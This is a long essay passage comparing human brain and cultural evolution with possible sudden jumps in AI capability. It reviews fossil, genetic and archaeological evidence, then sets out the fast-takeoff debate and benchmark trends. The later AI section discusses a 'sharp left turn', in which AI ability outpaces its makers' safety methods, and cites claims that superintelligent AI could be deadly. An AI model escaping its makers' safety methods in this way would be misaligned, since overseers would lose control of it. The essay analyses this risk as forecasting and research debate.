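| *Homo sapiens* in the Ice Age | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* today | 1,330 | more than 500 |

The table has one average for each species, so it would look like a staircase even if brains had grown smoothly. To see how brains grew, researchers also have to compare dated skulls within a species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) did this with 285 skulls in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They allowed for body size, since bigger animals tend to have bigger brains, and for how closely the species were related. Many fossils have uncertain dates and body weights, so they ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values.

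Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew over time within species. New species started at roughly the relative brain size their predecessors had reached, with no extra jump. Growth was slow in the australopiths, faster in later species, and fastest in the Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also finds that growth sped up. Püschel and colleagues say the acceleration fits a feedback between brains and something like culture or language, though other causes could produce the same curve.

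Tattersall and colleagues instead think that brain growth was episodic and irregular, and that it happened separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. Their main objection to gradual accounts is that researchers group too many fossils into too few species. If three species followed one another, each lasting 200,000 years, with brains that stayed at 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 millilitres, anyone who mistook them for a single species would report that its brain grew steadily for 600,000 years. Püschel and colleagues got much the same result with several ways of classifying the fossils. That is a good answer to the objection, but it can't rule out species that nobody has recognised yet.

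This dispute matters less than it seems to for the question of whether minds jumped. Between the australopiths and Ice Age humans, brains grew by about 1,000 millilitres in roughly three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years. That is less than a hundredth of a millilitre per generation. If all the growth had happened in ten bursts of 10,000 years each, brains would still have grown by only a quarter of a millilitre per generation during a burst. The brains of two healthy neighbours can easily differ by 100 millilitres. A palaeontologist may reasonably call such a burst sudden, but the difference between parents and their children would have been too small for them to notice.

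The last two rows of the table also pose a problem for anyone who equates brain size with achievement. If the 29 Ice Age skulls are representative, human brains have since shrunk by about a tenth, over the same period that people learned to farm, write and build rockets.

### Hominins whose brains stayed small

Two late species kept small brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, when our species was already emerging. The two skulls in Tattersall and colleagues' table average 512 millilitres. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until perhaps 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of about 430 millilitres.

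In 2023 the palaeoanthropologist Lee Berger and his team claimed that *Homo naledi* had buried its dead in a South African cave and engraved the walls. If a hominin with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's did these things, brain size would matter much less than most researchers think. The journal's reviewers found the evidence inadequate. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues then argued that the team hadn't shown that anybody dug the supposed graves, or that the marks on the walls were artificial and as old as the bones. Berger's team published a longer defence in 2025, but the claim is still far from established. Key says that no tools or other artefacts can yet be linked to the species.

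*Homo floresiensis* may be the better test. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* says it made sophisticated tools. If so, a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's can support much more toolmaking than any wild chimpanzee does. But its ancestors may have had larger brains, and its own brain could have kept their organisation as it shrank. Neither species is known to have built up the kind of technology found at later *Homo sapiens* sites. At most, they show that hominins could do well for a very long time without big brains, and so that nothing was driving every hominin towards a mind like ours.

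### A scaled-up primate brain

Volume is a crude measure, because brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counting the nuclei in small samples and scaling up. Her team found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. These figures come from the brains of only four men, aged 50 to 71.

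Suzana Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons are packed almost as tightly in large brains as in small ones. She calculated from other primates that a brain as heavy as ours should have about 93 billion neurons, which is close to the 86 billion her team counted. The African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has fewer than 6 billion. Whales are harder to explain, because another team, using a different method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has some 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than a human has.

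According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, a difference of about 8 billion. Their density is typical of primates. This suggests that the number of neurons, rather than their density, is the basis of human capacity.

It is less clear whether every part of the brain grew in proportion. The part most often proposed to have grown disproportionately is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which helps with planning and self-control. Herculano-Houzel's team found that it has about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) instead found that its share of the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and its share of the white matter beneath, which contains the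 connections, up to 1.7 times as large. The results conflict partly because the teams drew the region's border in different places and measured different things.

Even an unusually large share needn't mean that selection favoured the prefrontal cortex in particular. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite evidence that it was already growing faster than the rest of the brain in an ancestor we share with other apes. Suppose that whenever the rest of the cortex triples, the prefrontal cortex grows by a factor of 3 to the power 1.2, or about 3.7. A human brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's would then have about a quarter more prefrontal cortex relative to the rest, purely from following the old rule. That increase could still have useful effects.

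Differences in wiring are stronger evidence against simple scaling. The bundle of fibres between the language areas is larger in humans, and human neurons have longer and more branched extensions than chimpanzee neurons in every part of the cortex that researchers have compared. These are also differences of degree. One study of the prefrontal cortex found a cell type only in humans, but it was an immune cell, not a neuron.

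The evidence on brains therefore points to gradual but uneven growth, with some changes in proportion and connection. It can't exclude a sudden change in wiring, because wiring leaves almost no trace in a skull.

### Why human and chimpanzee DNA is 95% or 99% the same

People often say that humans and chimpanzees share nearly 99% of their DNA, but others put the figure at 95%. Both can be right, depending on whether missing letters count as differences. Suppose two stretches of DNA were once identical and 100 letters long, and one of them has since had one letter changed and lost four others. Of the 96 letters that can still be lined up, 95 match, which is about 99%. If the four missing letters count as differences, 95 out of 100 match, which is 95%.

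The measured difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes also depends on which changes are counted. The first draft of the chimpanzee genome, published in 2005, differed from the human genome in about 1.2% of the letters that could be lined up. The geneticist Roy Britten had earlier counted inserted and deleted letters as well, in a much smaller sample, and got a total difference of about 5%. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* gives about 4%, made up of more than 35 million single-letter differences and over 90 million letters' worth of insertions, deletions and other rearrangements.

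All these figures left out much of the most repetitive DNA, which older methods couldn't read. Yoo and colleagues read nearly all of this DNA in six ape species. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in the genome they compared it with. This range covers several species, so it isn't a figure for humans and chimpanzees specifically. The older 99% figure describes only the parts that line up, so the new finding doesn't contradict it. Much of the unmatched DNA consists of repeats that multiply and shrink quickly, and some of it fails to match only because software can't align repeats reliably. More than 99% of human genes have a counterpart in each ape.

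The complete genomes help researchers find differences that matter, since some of the genes that humans have gained lie in those repetitive regions. They also help researchers avoid mistaking one person's quirk for a human trait, a risk when comparing one person with one chimpanzee. For this reason, *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved* compares eight human sequences with twelve from other apes.

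These percentages don't measure how different two minds should be. One change in a gene that controls brain growth could matter more than a hundred thousand changes in repetitive DNA, which may do nothing.

### Genes that make more neurons

Researchers have found several such genes. One family, *NOTCH2NL*, arose when part of an older gene was copied. Humans have three working versions, while other apes have only a broken one. The proteins help the cells that produce neurons keep multiplying before they turn into neurons. When experimenters made mouse embryos produce extra NOTCH2NL protein, the embryos had more of these cells. When experimenters removed two of the human genes from organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, the cells turned into neurons too early. About 72% of people who have lost the stretch of chromosome that contains these genes have unusually small heads,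 and 42% of people with an extra copy of it have large heads. But the same stretch contains many other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not explain all of these differences in head size.

Another human gene, *ARHGAP11B*, also arose from a partial copy. In mice it increased a different group of neuron-producing cells and sometimes made the normally smooth surface of the brain fold. In marmosets, small monkeys with smooth brains, it made the brain slightly larger and added a fold. However, it did this by thickening the cortex, while the human cortex has more area than that of other apes but isn't thicker.

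A third change affects when and how strongly the gene *FZD8* is active. A stretch of DNA near this gene hardly varies among other animals but changed quickly in humans. In mice that carried extra *FZD8* controlled by the human version of this stretch, neuron-producing cells multiplied more and the cortex became slightly larger.

Nobody has good grounds for calling any of these the gene for human intelligence. The effects were small, and most of the experiments added genes at unnatural levels or in unnatural places. A larger brain also doesn't show that a mouse is more intelligent. In a database of 76,215 genomes from healthy people, several people have no working copy of *ARHGAP11B*, and others lack one of the three *NOTCH2NL* genes entirely. If *ARHGAP11B* had made us human, people without a working copy should be very unusual, yet they seem to be healthy. Other genes may compensate for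 the missing ones, but that is also a reason to doubt that any single gene was decisive. A fairer test would put each human change into the matching place in a chimpanzee's cells and grow organoids from them. That could show an effect on neurons, but not on thinking.

Changes like these could in principle enlarge a brain suddenly. If the founding cells of the cortex all divided once more before producing neurons, the number of neurons would double. Something like this seems to have happened in part, since human brain organoids stay longer in the fastest phase of cell division than those of chimpanzees and gorillas. But fossil skulls don't show brain size doubling in a single step.

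The ages of the copied genes also suggest a long series of changes. Geneticists estimate these ages from the number of mutations that have built up since each gene was copied. By such estimates, *ARHGAP11B* is about 5 million years old and the working *NOTCH2NL* genes are 3 to 4 million. *SRGAP2C*, which in mice slows the maturing of neurons and lets them form more connections, is about 2.4 million. Each copying event was a sudden change in one individual's DNA, but the genetic record so far looks like many such events spread over millions of years. It contains no sign of the single mutation that Chomsky and Berwick propose, though it can't yet exclude one, because researchers don't know what most human-specific changes do.

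### The number of steps in a stone tool

Stone tools are the longest record of hominin behaviour. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the tools' complexity by counting the distinct steps needed to make them. They analysed 62 toolmaking methods from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*.

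They also needed to know how complex a tool could get without cumulative culture. For this baseline they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, tools that modern people made without training, and stones that experimenters had struck at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* report the ranges:

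| | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The tools are clearly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by then. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar date, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, because late hand-axes and stone points fixed to handles are very hard to learn to make just by watching. Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, so whatever made such tools possible wasn't confined to our species.

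The date is a minimum age for culture in general. A net or a rope can take many steps to make and rots within a few years, so the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi suggests that complex techniques with perishable materials could be older. There are 62 examples for 3.3 million years, so one surprising find could also shift the boundaries.

Part of the baseline comes from people with modern brains. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, all 25 untrained participants began striking flakes without a demonstration, and 22 made and used cutting tools. So modern humans, at least, can make the simplest stone tools without a tradition to learn from. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with eleven chimpanzees in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, and none succeeded. Kanzi did learn to strike flakes,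 but he had human teachers.

If those results are representative, the hominins at Lomekwi could already do something that untaught chimpanzees don't, more than two million years before the tools exceed the baseline. Their brains were about the size of an ape's, and Tattersall and colleagues note that the first stone tools appeared without any growth in the brain. So at least one change in what hominins could do, or wanted to do, came well before large brains or complex technology. Moore and Perston (2016), in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, warn against inferring much more than that from early tools, since researchers often judge what making a tool required by watching skilled modern stoneworkers, who may work quite differently.

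Once hominins learned to flake stone, they seem to have kept the technique. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports no gap between dated African sites long enough to suggest that everyone had forgotten it. Hominins apparently kept the technique for a million years while hardly improving it, as one would expect if each maker could have reinvented it.

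The rise after 600,000 years ago is rapid only compared with what came before. The most complex tools went from 7 steps to 18, an average of one more step every 55,000 years. A culture that had just passed the threshold in Henrich's model could show this pattern without any sudden change in its members' minds.

### The revolution of 50,000 years ago

By 300,000 years ago some Africans had faces much like ours, and skeletons that are modern in nearly every respect are well over 100,000 years old. But the richest early finds of carved figures, cave paintings, jewellery and finely made bone tools date from the last 50,000 years. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that about 50,000 years ago a genetic change reorganised the human brain in a way that isn't visible in fossil skulls, perhaps making fully modern language possible. He argued that these people then spread out of Africa and replaced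 everyone else.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that the revolution was an illusion caused by looking mainly at Europe. Modern humans reached Europe late and brought their habits with them, so the habits seem to appear there all at once. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks found the same habits appearing one at a time over more than 200,000 years. People made blades and used pigment long before they made beads. Later excavations at Blombos Cave in South Africa uncovered engraved red ochre and shell beads more than 70,000 years old, and beads from Morocco are about twice that age.

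Such finds are rare before 50,000 years ago and common afterwards, as Klein could point out, but older sites are fewer and worse preserved, and beads may have become common because populations grew. The supposed mutation would also have arrived too late. The ancestors of some southern African peoples had largely separated from those of other living people well over 100,000 years ago, and humans reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago. Since all living peoples have language, art and complex tools, a mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through groups that were already scattered across continents.

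In *The Revolution That Still Isn't* (2023), a review of newer evidence, Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will also reject a sudden revolution, but they doubt that modern behaviour built up steadily across Africa. New techniques appeared in one region and not others, and sometimes disappeared again. Southern Africa's finely worked Still Bay points, for example, lasted from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago. This patchiness is hard to explain by changes in the brain, since people would have had to gain and lose a faculty every few thousand years. It is much easier to explain if groups shared the same abilities but differed in their numbers, neighbours and needs.

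Behaviour changed quickly at some times and places, much more quickly than brains did. The record offers little support for a sudden change in human minds 50,000 years ago. It is less informative about earlier periods, since a new ability may at first leave no durable trace.

### Why modern humans went so long without farming or writing

If our species is 300,000 years old, it spent about 96% of its history without farming and 98% without writing. An observer who knew nothing about human biology and had only a dated list of human inventions might well conclude that people became far more intelligent about 12,000 years ago, and again about 5,000 years ago.

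She would be wrong about both. Farming began independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within a few thousand years. The peoples of the Americas had by then been separated from those of Asia for thousands of years, so no new gene could have spread to all of them in time. But they all experienced a change in climate when the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, as conditions became warmer, wetter and much less erratic. Earlier, if someone had worked out how to plant wild grasses, the local climate might have changed before her descendants could live off the crop. Farming is also worthwhile only if people know a great deal about plants and storage, and foragers with plenty of wild food had little reason to work so hard.

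Writing, in turn, could develop only after farming. The earliest texts from Mesopotamia are mostly accounts of goods such as grain and beer, and a band of thirty people who all know one another has no need for such records. Once large settlements existed, people invented writing separately in at least three parts of the world. Children whose ancestors never wrote anything learn to read about as easily as other children if they get the same schooling. This is close to the exchange of newborns described earlier, and it shows that humans had the ability to learn to read long before writing existed.

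So what people achieve can jump enormously while their minds stay the same. An earlier jump in individual minds could still have separated the first toolmakers from other apes, or *Homo erectus* from the australopiths. But the date of an invention is a poor guide to the date of the ability behind it, and judging by moon rockets greatly exaggerates the inborn difference between humans and chimpanzees. A fairer comparison would set chimpanzees beside people of 100,000 years ago, who had no crops or cities. They did have fire, stone-tipped spears, ornaments in some places and, very probably, language, so the difference would still be large.

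## What the human case says about jumps in artificial intelligence

Some writers on AI see the human step as a warning. Modest changes to an ape's brain took our lineage from cracking nuts to building rockets, so a modest improvement to an AI might widen its abilities just as dramatically. AI researchers call such a rapid rise a *fast takeoff*. The inference needs five premises:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share a design, and the differences between them are small.
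2. Humans can learn to do vastly more than chimpanzees can.
3. The changes in the brain caused most of that gap.
4. They had such a large effect because of how minds work in general, not because of something peculiar to natural selection.
5. AI developers haven't yet reached the point where small changes have such effects, and will reach it without much warning.

Even if all five are true, they show only that the generality of AI may jump, because a single case is weak evidence of how often jumps happen. The human step was also fast only by the standards of evolution. Comparing it to progress in AI requires counting changes instead of years, and nobody knows how many changes to a brain correspond to one new AI model.

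A step that was small for evolution may be much larger for AI developers. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of them very slow. Fixing one that crawls because of a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon, but an inventor whose first home-made car is equally slow might be two centuries from building a rocket car. Grace is discussing differences among humans, and a chimpanzee isn't a broken human, but her point partly applies here. The human brain was a short step from an ape's brain, which already contained the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas AI developers start from somewhere else.

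### What natural selection was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that the human jump came from a change in what natural selection favoured. Chimpanzees didn't leave more offspring by being good at science or at accumulating culture, so selection may not have favoured simple changes that would have made them much better at both. Once such abilities helped their owners leave more offspring, those changes could spread quickly. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to make easy improvements as they become available. He expects that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already transforming the economy.

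Christiano calls this a "slow" takeoff, but it would feel fast to most people. He defines it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. He gave a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo asks whether culture would have grown more smoothly if selection had favoured it all along. He suspects that culture might not benefit a species until the species is already good at other things. For example, raising each learner's chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles how long the skill is likely to last. A commenter on the essay objects that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so each skill might have its own threshold and the number of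 skills a species can pass on might rise gradually.

Ngo also proposes a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that their progress would be much steadier than ours. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump like ours. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defends Christiano in the same discussion, expects steadier progress. He compares natural selection to a physics student who eventually needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly because of the mathematics she already knows. Her algebra would improve suddenly, but only because she had been studying something else before.

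Nobody can run the monkey experiment, but Ngo also replies that developers overlook things too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed neural networks for years. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, in which case they aren't selecting directly for usefulness either.

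A delay in finding an idea matters more if ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects. Suppose a system's ability is its computing power times the quality of its method. An idea that raises the quality from 1 to 2 adds 1 unit of ability when computing power is 1, but 100 units if nobody thinks of it until computing power is 100. If ability were the sum of the two, the idea would add 1 unit whenever it came. Ngo thinks AI may have moved from roughly adding the two to roughly multiplying them, though he is very unsure.

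He also gives a good reason to expect smoother progress in machines. People can make up for an AI's weaknesses, so an AI that does half of a job well is already useful. A wild animal has to do everything it needs to survive without that help, so it would gain little from having only some of an engineer's skills.

Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look different when engineers aim for generality. But he thinks the human case shows that a small set of changes can bring ability in many domains at once, and that wanting a more gradual route doesn't mean there is one. He points out that no other primate drives a car with only ten times as many accidents as a human, and that chimpanzees haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano could answer that nobody ever selected primates for driving. The examples fit both views, because the two men disagree about what would have happened under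 a kind of selection that never took place.

### How much of the jump was culture

A "sharp left turn" is a sudden burst of general ability in an AI, especially one that its makers' safety methods can't keep up with. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans had such a burst for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry improvements forward. Humans became able to pass on part of what they learned.

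Pope estimates that a brain adjusts itself at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This assumes that one adjustment in one brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. But even if the result is a thousand times too high, culture still advances a hundred times as fast as genes.

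AI developers waste less learning than evolution did, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training billions of short-lived systems and discarding each one to make a small change to the design. They usually train each new leading model from scratch, but it uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so saving the earlier work would speed up progress only moderately. Pope concludes that forecasts about AI shouldn't refer to human evolution at all. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AIs could help with AI research or seek out training data that would make them more capable.

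*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since the details always differ. Pope's standard is reasonable if we know what caused the human jump and that it can't happen in AI, but the cause is still in dispute. Chimpanzees, whales and even bumblebees pass on some of what they learn, so in humans something widened a channel that was already partly open. Pope himself says that brains improved smoothly and that this mattered little until culture could accumulate, which is a threshold effect. His account therefore still has a threshold, but puts it in the accumulation of culture, where AI may not have one.

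Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), also thinks the comparison credits individual brains with the work of culture. He says the largest leap came between early and modern humans, whose brains were much alike, and that it was a leap from nothing to something. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier inventions, and chimpanzees have neither. A future mind could improve on our physics, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Vinding adds that humans, unlike chimpanzees, understand enough about computation, economics and physical limits to say a good deal about minds far more capable than their own.

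This is a good reason to doubt that advanced AI would baffle us as much as we baffle chimpanzees, but a weaker reason to expect gradual progress. A machine could learn thousands of domains in a year, even if humans already knew all of them. And the limited progress of apes raised among people suggests that some difference between individual brains had to come first.

Vinding also uses chess to question the idea that AI will pass quickly through the human range of ability. On the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games, a beginner scores about 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play, which would put Carlsen much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times as much computing power, to get from beating novices to beating Kasparov. However, AlphaZero went from random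 moves to surpassing the best humans in less than four hours of training. How quickly AI crosses the human range therefore depends on whether one measures research time or training time.

### Thresholds that AI may already have passed

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that AI will repeat the human sequence. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that language and science may have been thresholds for humans but not for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. A language model learns from what people wrote, so it begins with a large part of the culture our ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate. This concession agrees with much of what Pope and Vinding say.

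Machines may not have a size threshold either. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion adjustable weights, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and this 1,200-fold increase amounts to more than six triplings. The models improved greatly, but not by six steps as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans. The comparison is loose because weights aren't neurons, but it counts against the idea that tripling the size of any learning system is enough to produce such a step.

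Yudkowsky and Soares think AI might be missing a different piece. Humans have always had long-term memory and learned continuously, whereas a language model usually stops changing once its training ends. Fixing this might make an AI's other abilities far more useful all at once. Such a jump would also be more like the human one Pope describes than he acknowledges. A model can work out a great deal during one conversation and lose it afterwards, much as animals lose what they learn when they die, though developers can save some of it in notes or use it to train the next model.

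A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* doubts that continuous learning would cause a jump. The commenter argues that if continuous learning is at first less efficient than ordinary training, and there is still enough training data, developers will keep using ordinary training. A jump would require a sudden large improvement in continuous learning, and an equally sudden and large one in any other method would also cause a jump.

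The two authors add that AIs that build better AIs could create a feedback loop, which they compare to nuclear fission, whether or not anything similar happened in humans. They think AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds, but their argument that superintelligent AI would be deadly doesn't depend on it arriving suddenly. They see thresholds mainly as a reason to act early.

### How progress can look both smooth and sudden

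Recent AI progress looks steady on some measures and abrupt on others. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives a rate of about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a similar rate.

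Results are very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The games come without instructions. ARC Prize (2026) says they reward learning on the fly, exploring efficiently and setting one's own goals when the objective isn't clear. Humans can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation then reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

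Both pictures can be accurate. Suppose a model's ability rises steadily, and each extra point multiplies its odds of success on a test, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by a fixed amount. On a test where all the tasks are about equally hard, the odds might triple every month. On one that mixes easy and hard tasks, they might rise by only 20% a month. These figures are invented:

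| Months | Ability index | Tasks equally hard | Tasks of mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 162.5 | 4% | 59% |
| 4 | 165 | 29% | 67% |
| 6 | 167.5 | 78% | 75% |
| 8 | 170 | 97% | 81% |

Someone who saw only the third column would report a breakthrough between the second and sixth months, even though ability rose no faster in that period than at any other time.

The ARC-AGI-3 results roughly follow this pattern. The best score, treated as odds, rose about 86-fold in the four months to late July and nearly fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly threefold per month in both periods. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, and the score isn't a simple success rate, because it also depends on how efficiently a model plays. But the results can be explained without a sudden change in the underlying ability.

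The setup of the games also matters a great deal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two setups, or "harnesses". The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons, carries forward notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse past work. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came from the Standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Changing what the model could carry forward may therefore have added about 37 points without any change to the model itself, which fits the suggestion that memory is an important missing piece.

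A harness can also contain much of the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness in a familiar game and 0% in an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore rejects harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

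The steady index is some evidence that leading models haven't recently gone through anything like the human step. It can't rule out a jump in what they accomplish, because its units are based on test results rather than effects on the world. People also encounter AI through particular tasks, so a company that sells one service may see AI go from useless to better than its staff within a few months, even while the index stays on trend.

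### Whether one factor describes language models

An index like Epoch's is most useful if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac found this pattern in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2024). They identified a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on both, with diminishing returns. Burnell, Hao and colleagues instead found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023).

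The two results are compatible, since related factors can have a general factor above them, and the choice of tests affects both results. It is also unclear what a general factor measures, since some models had far more training than others, and more training improves nearly everything. Many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so the 591 models provide fewer than 591 independent cases. As with *g* in humans, the factor doesn't show that any of the models is general, or that a small improvement would make one much more general.

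Models with high overall scores can still have odd gaps. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human mental abilities into ten kinds and gives each a tenth of the total marks. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, though these totals are out of date because GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. An average person would score well on all ten, a difference that a single total doesn't show.

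### Whether current models are already general

If current models already have general intelligence, a jump to generality can't still lie ahead. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argue in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current models do have it. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they judge intelligence by its breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by its depth within each one. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike way of thinking. They don't require control of a body either, because Stephen Hawking's disability didn't reduce his intelligence.

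Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In one study, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They say that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that we ask no more of people before calling them intelligent. Models make things up, but people also have false memories and biases.

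This is a strong case for breadth of competence. It is less convincing for breadth of learning, because olympiad medals and expert knowledge show what a model could do when its training ended. Chollet's definition of intelligence is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, so these achievements count for little under it. A new employee who knows less than the model can learn a firm's unwritten habits in a month and still know them a year later, while a model that relies on its notes may have to work out many of them again each time.

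Chen and colleagues could reply that some people with brain damage can't form lasting memories but still reason about many subjects, and nobody says they have lost their general intelligence. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores also helps their case, since those games test learning after training. But each game is short, and the model doesn't have to remember it the following week. A better test would give people and models the same unfamiliar job for several months, with the same instruction, and compare how much practice each needed and how much each retained.
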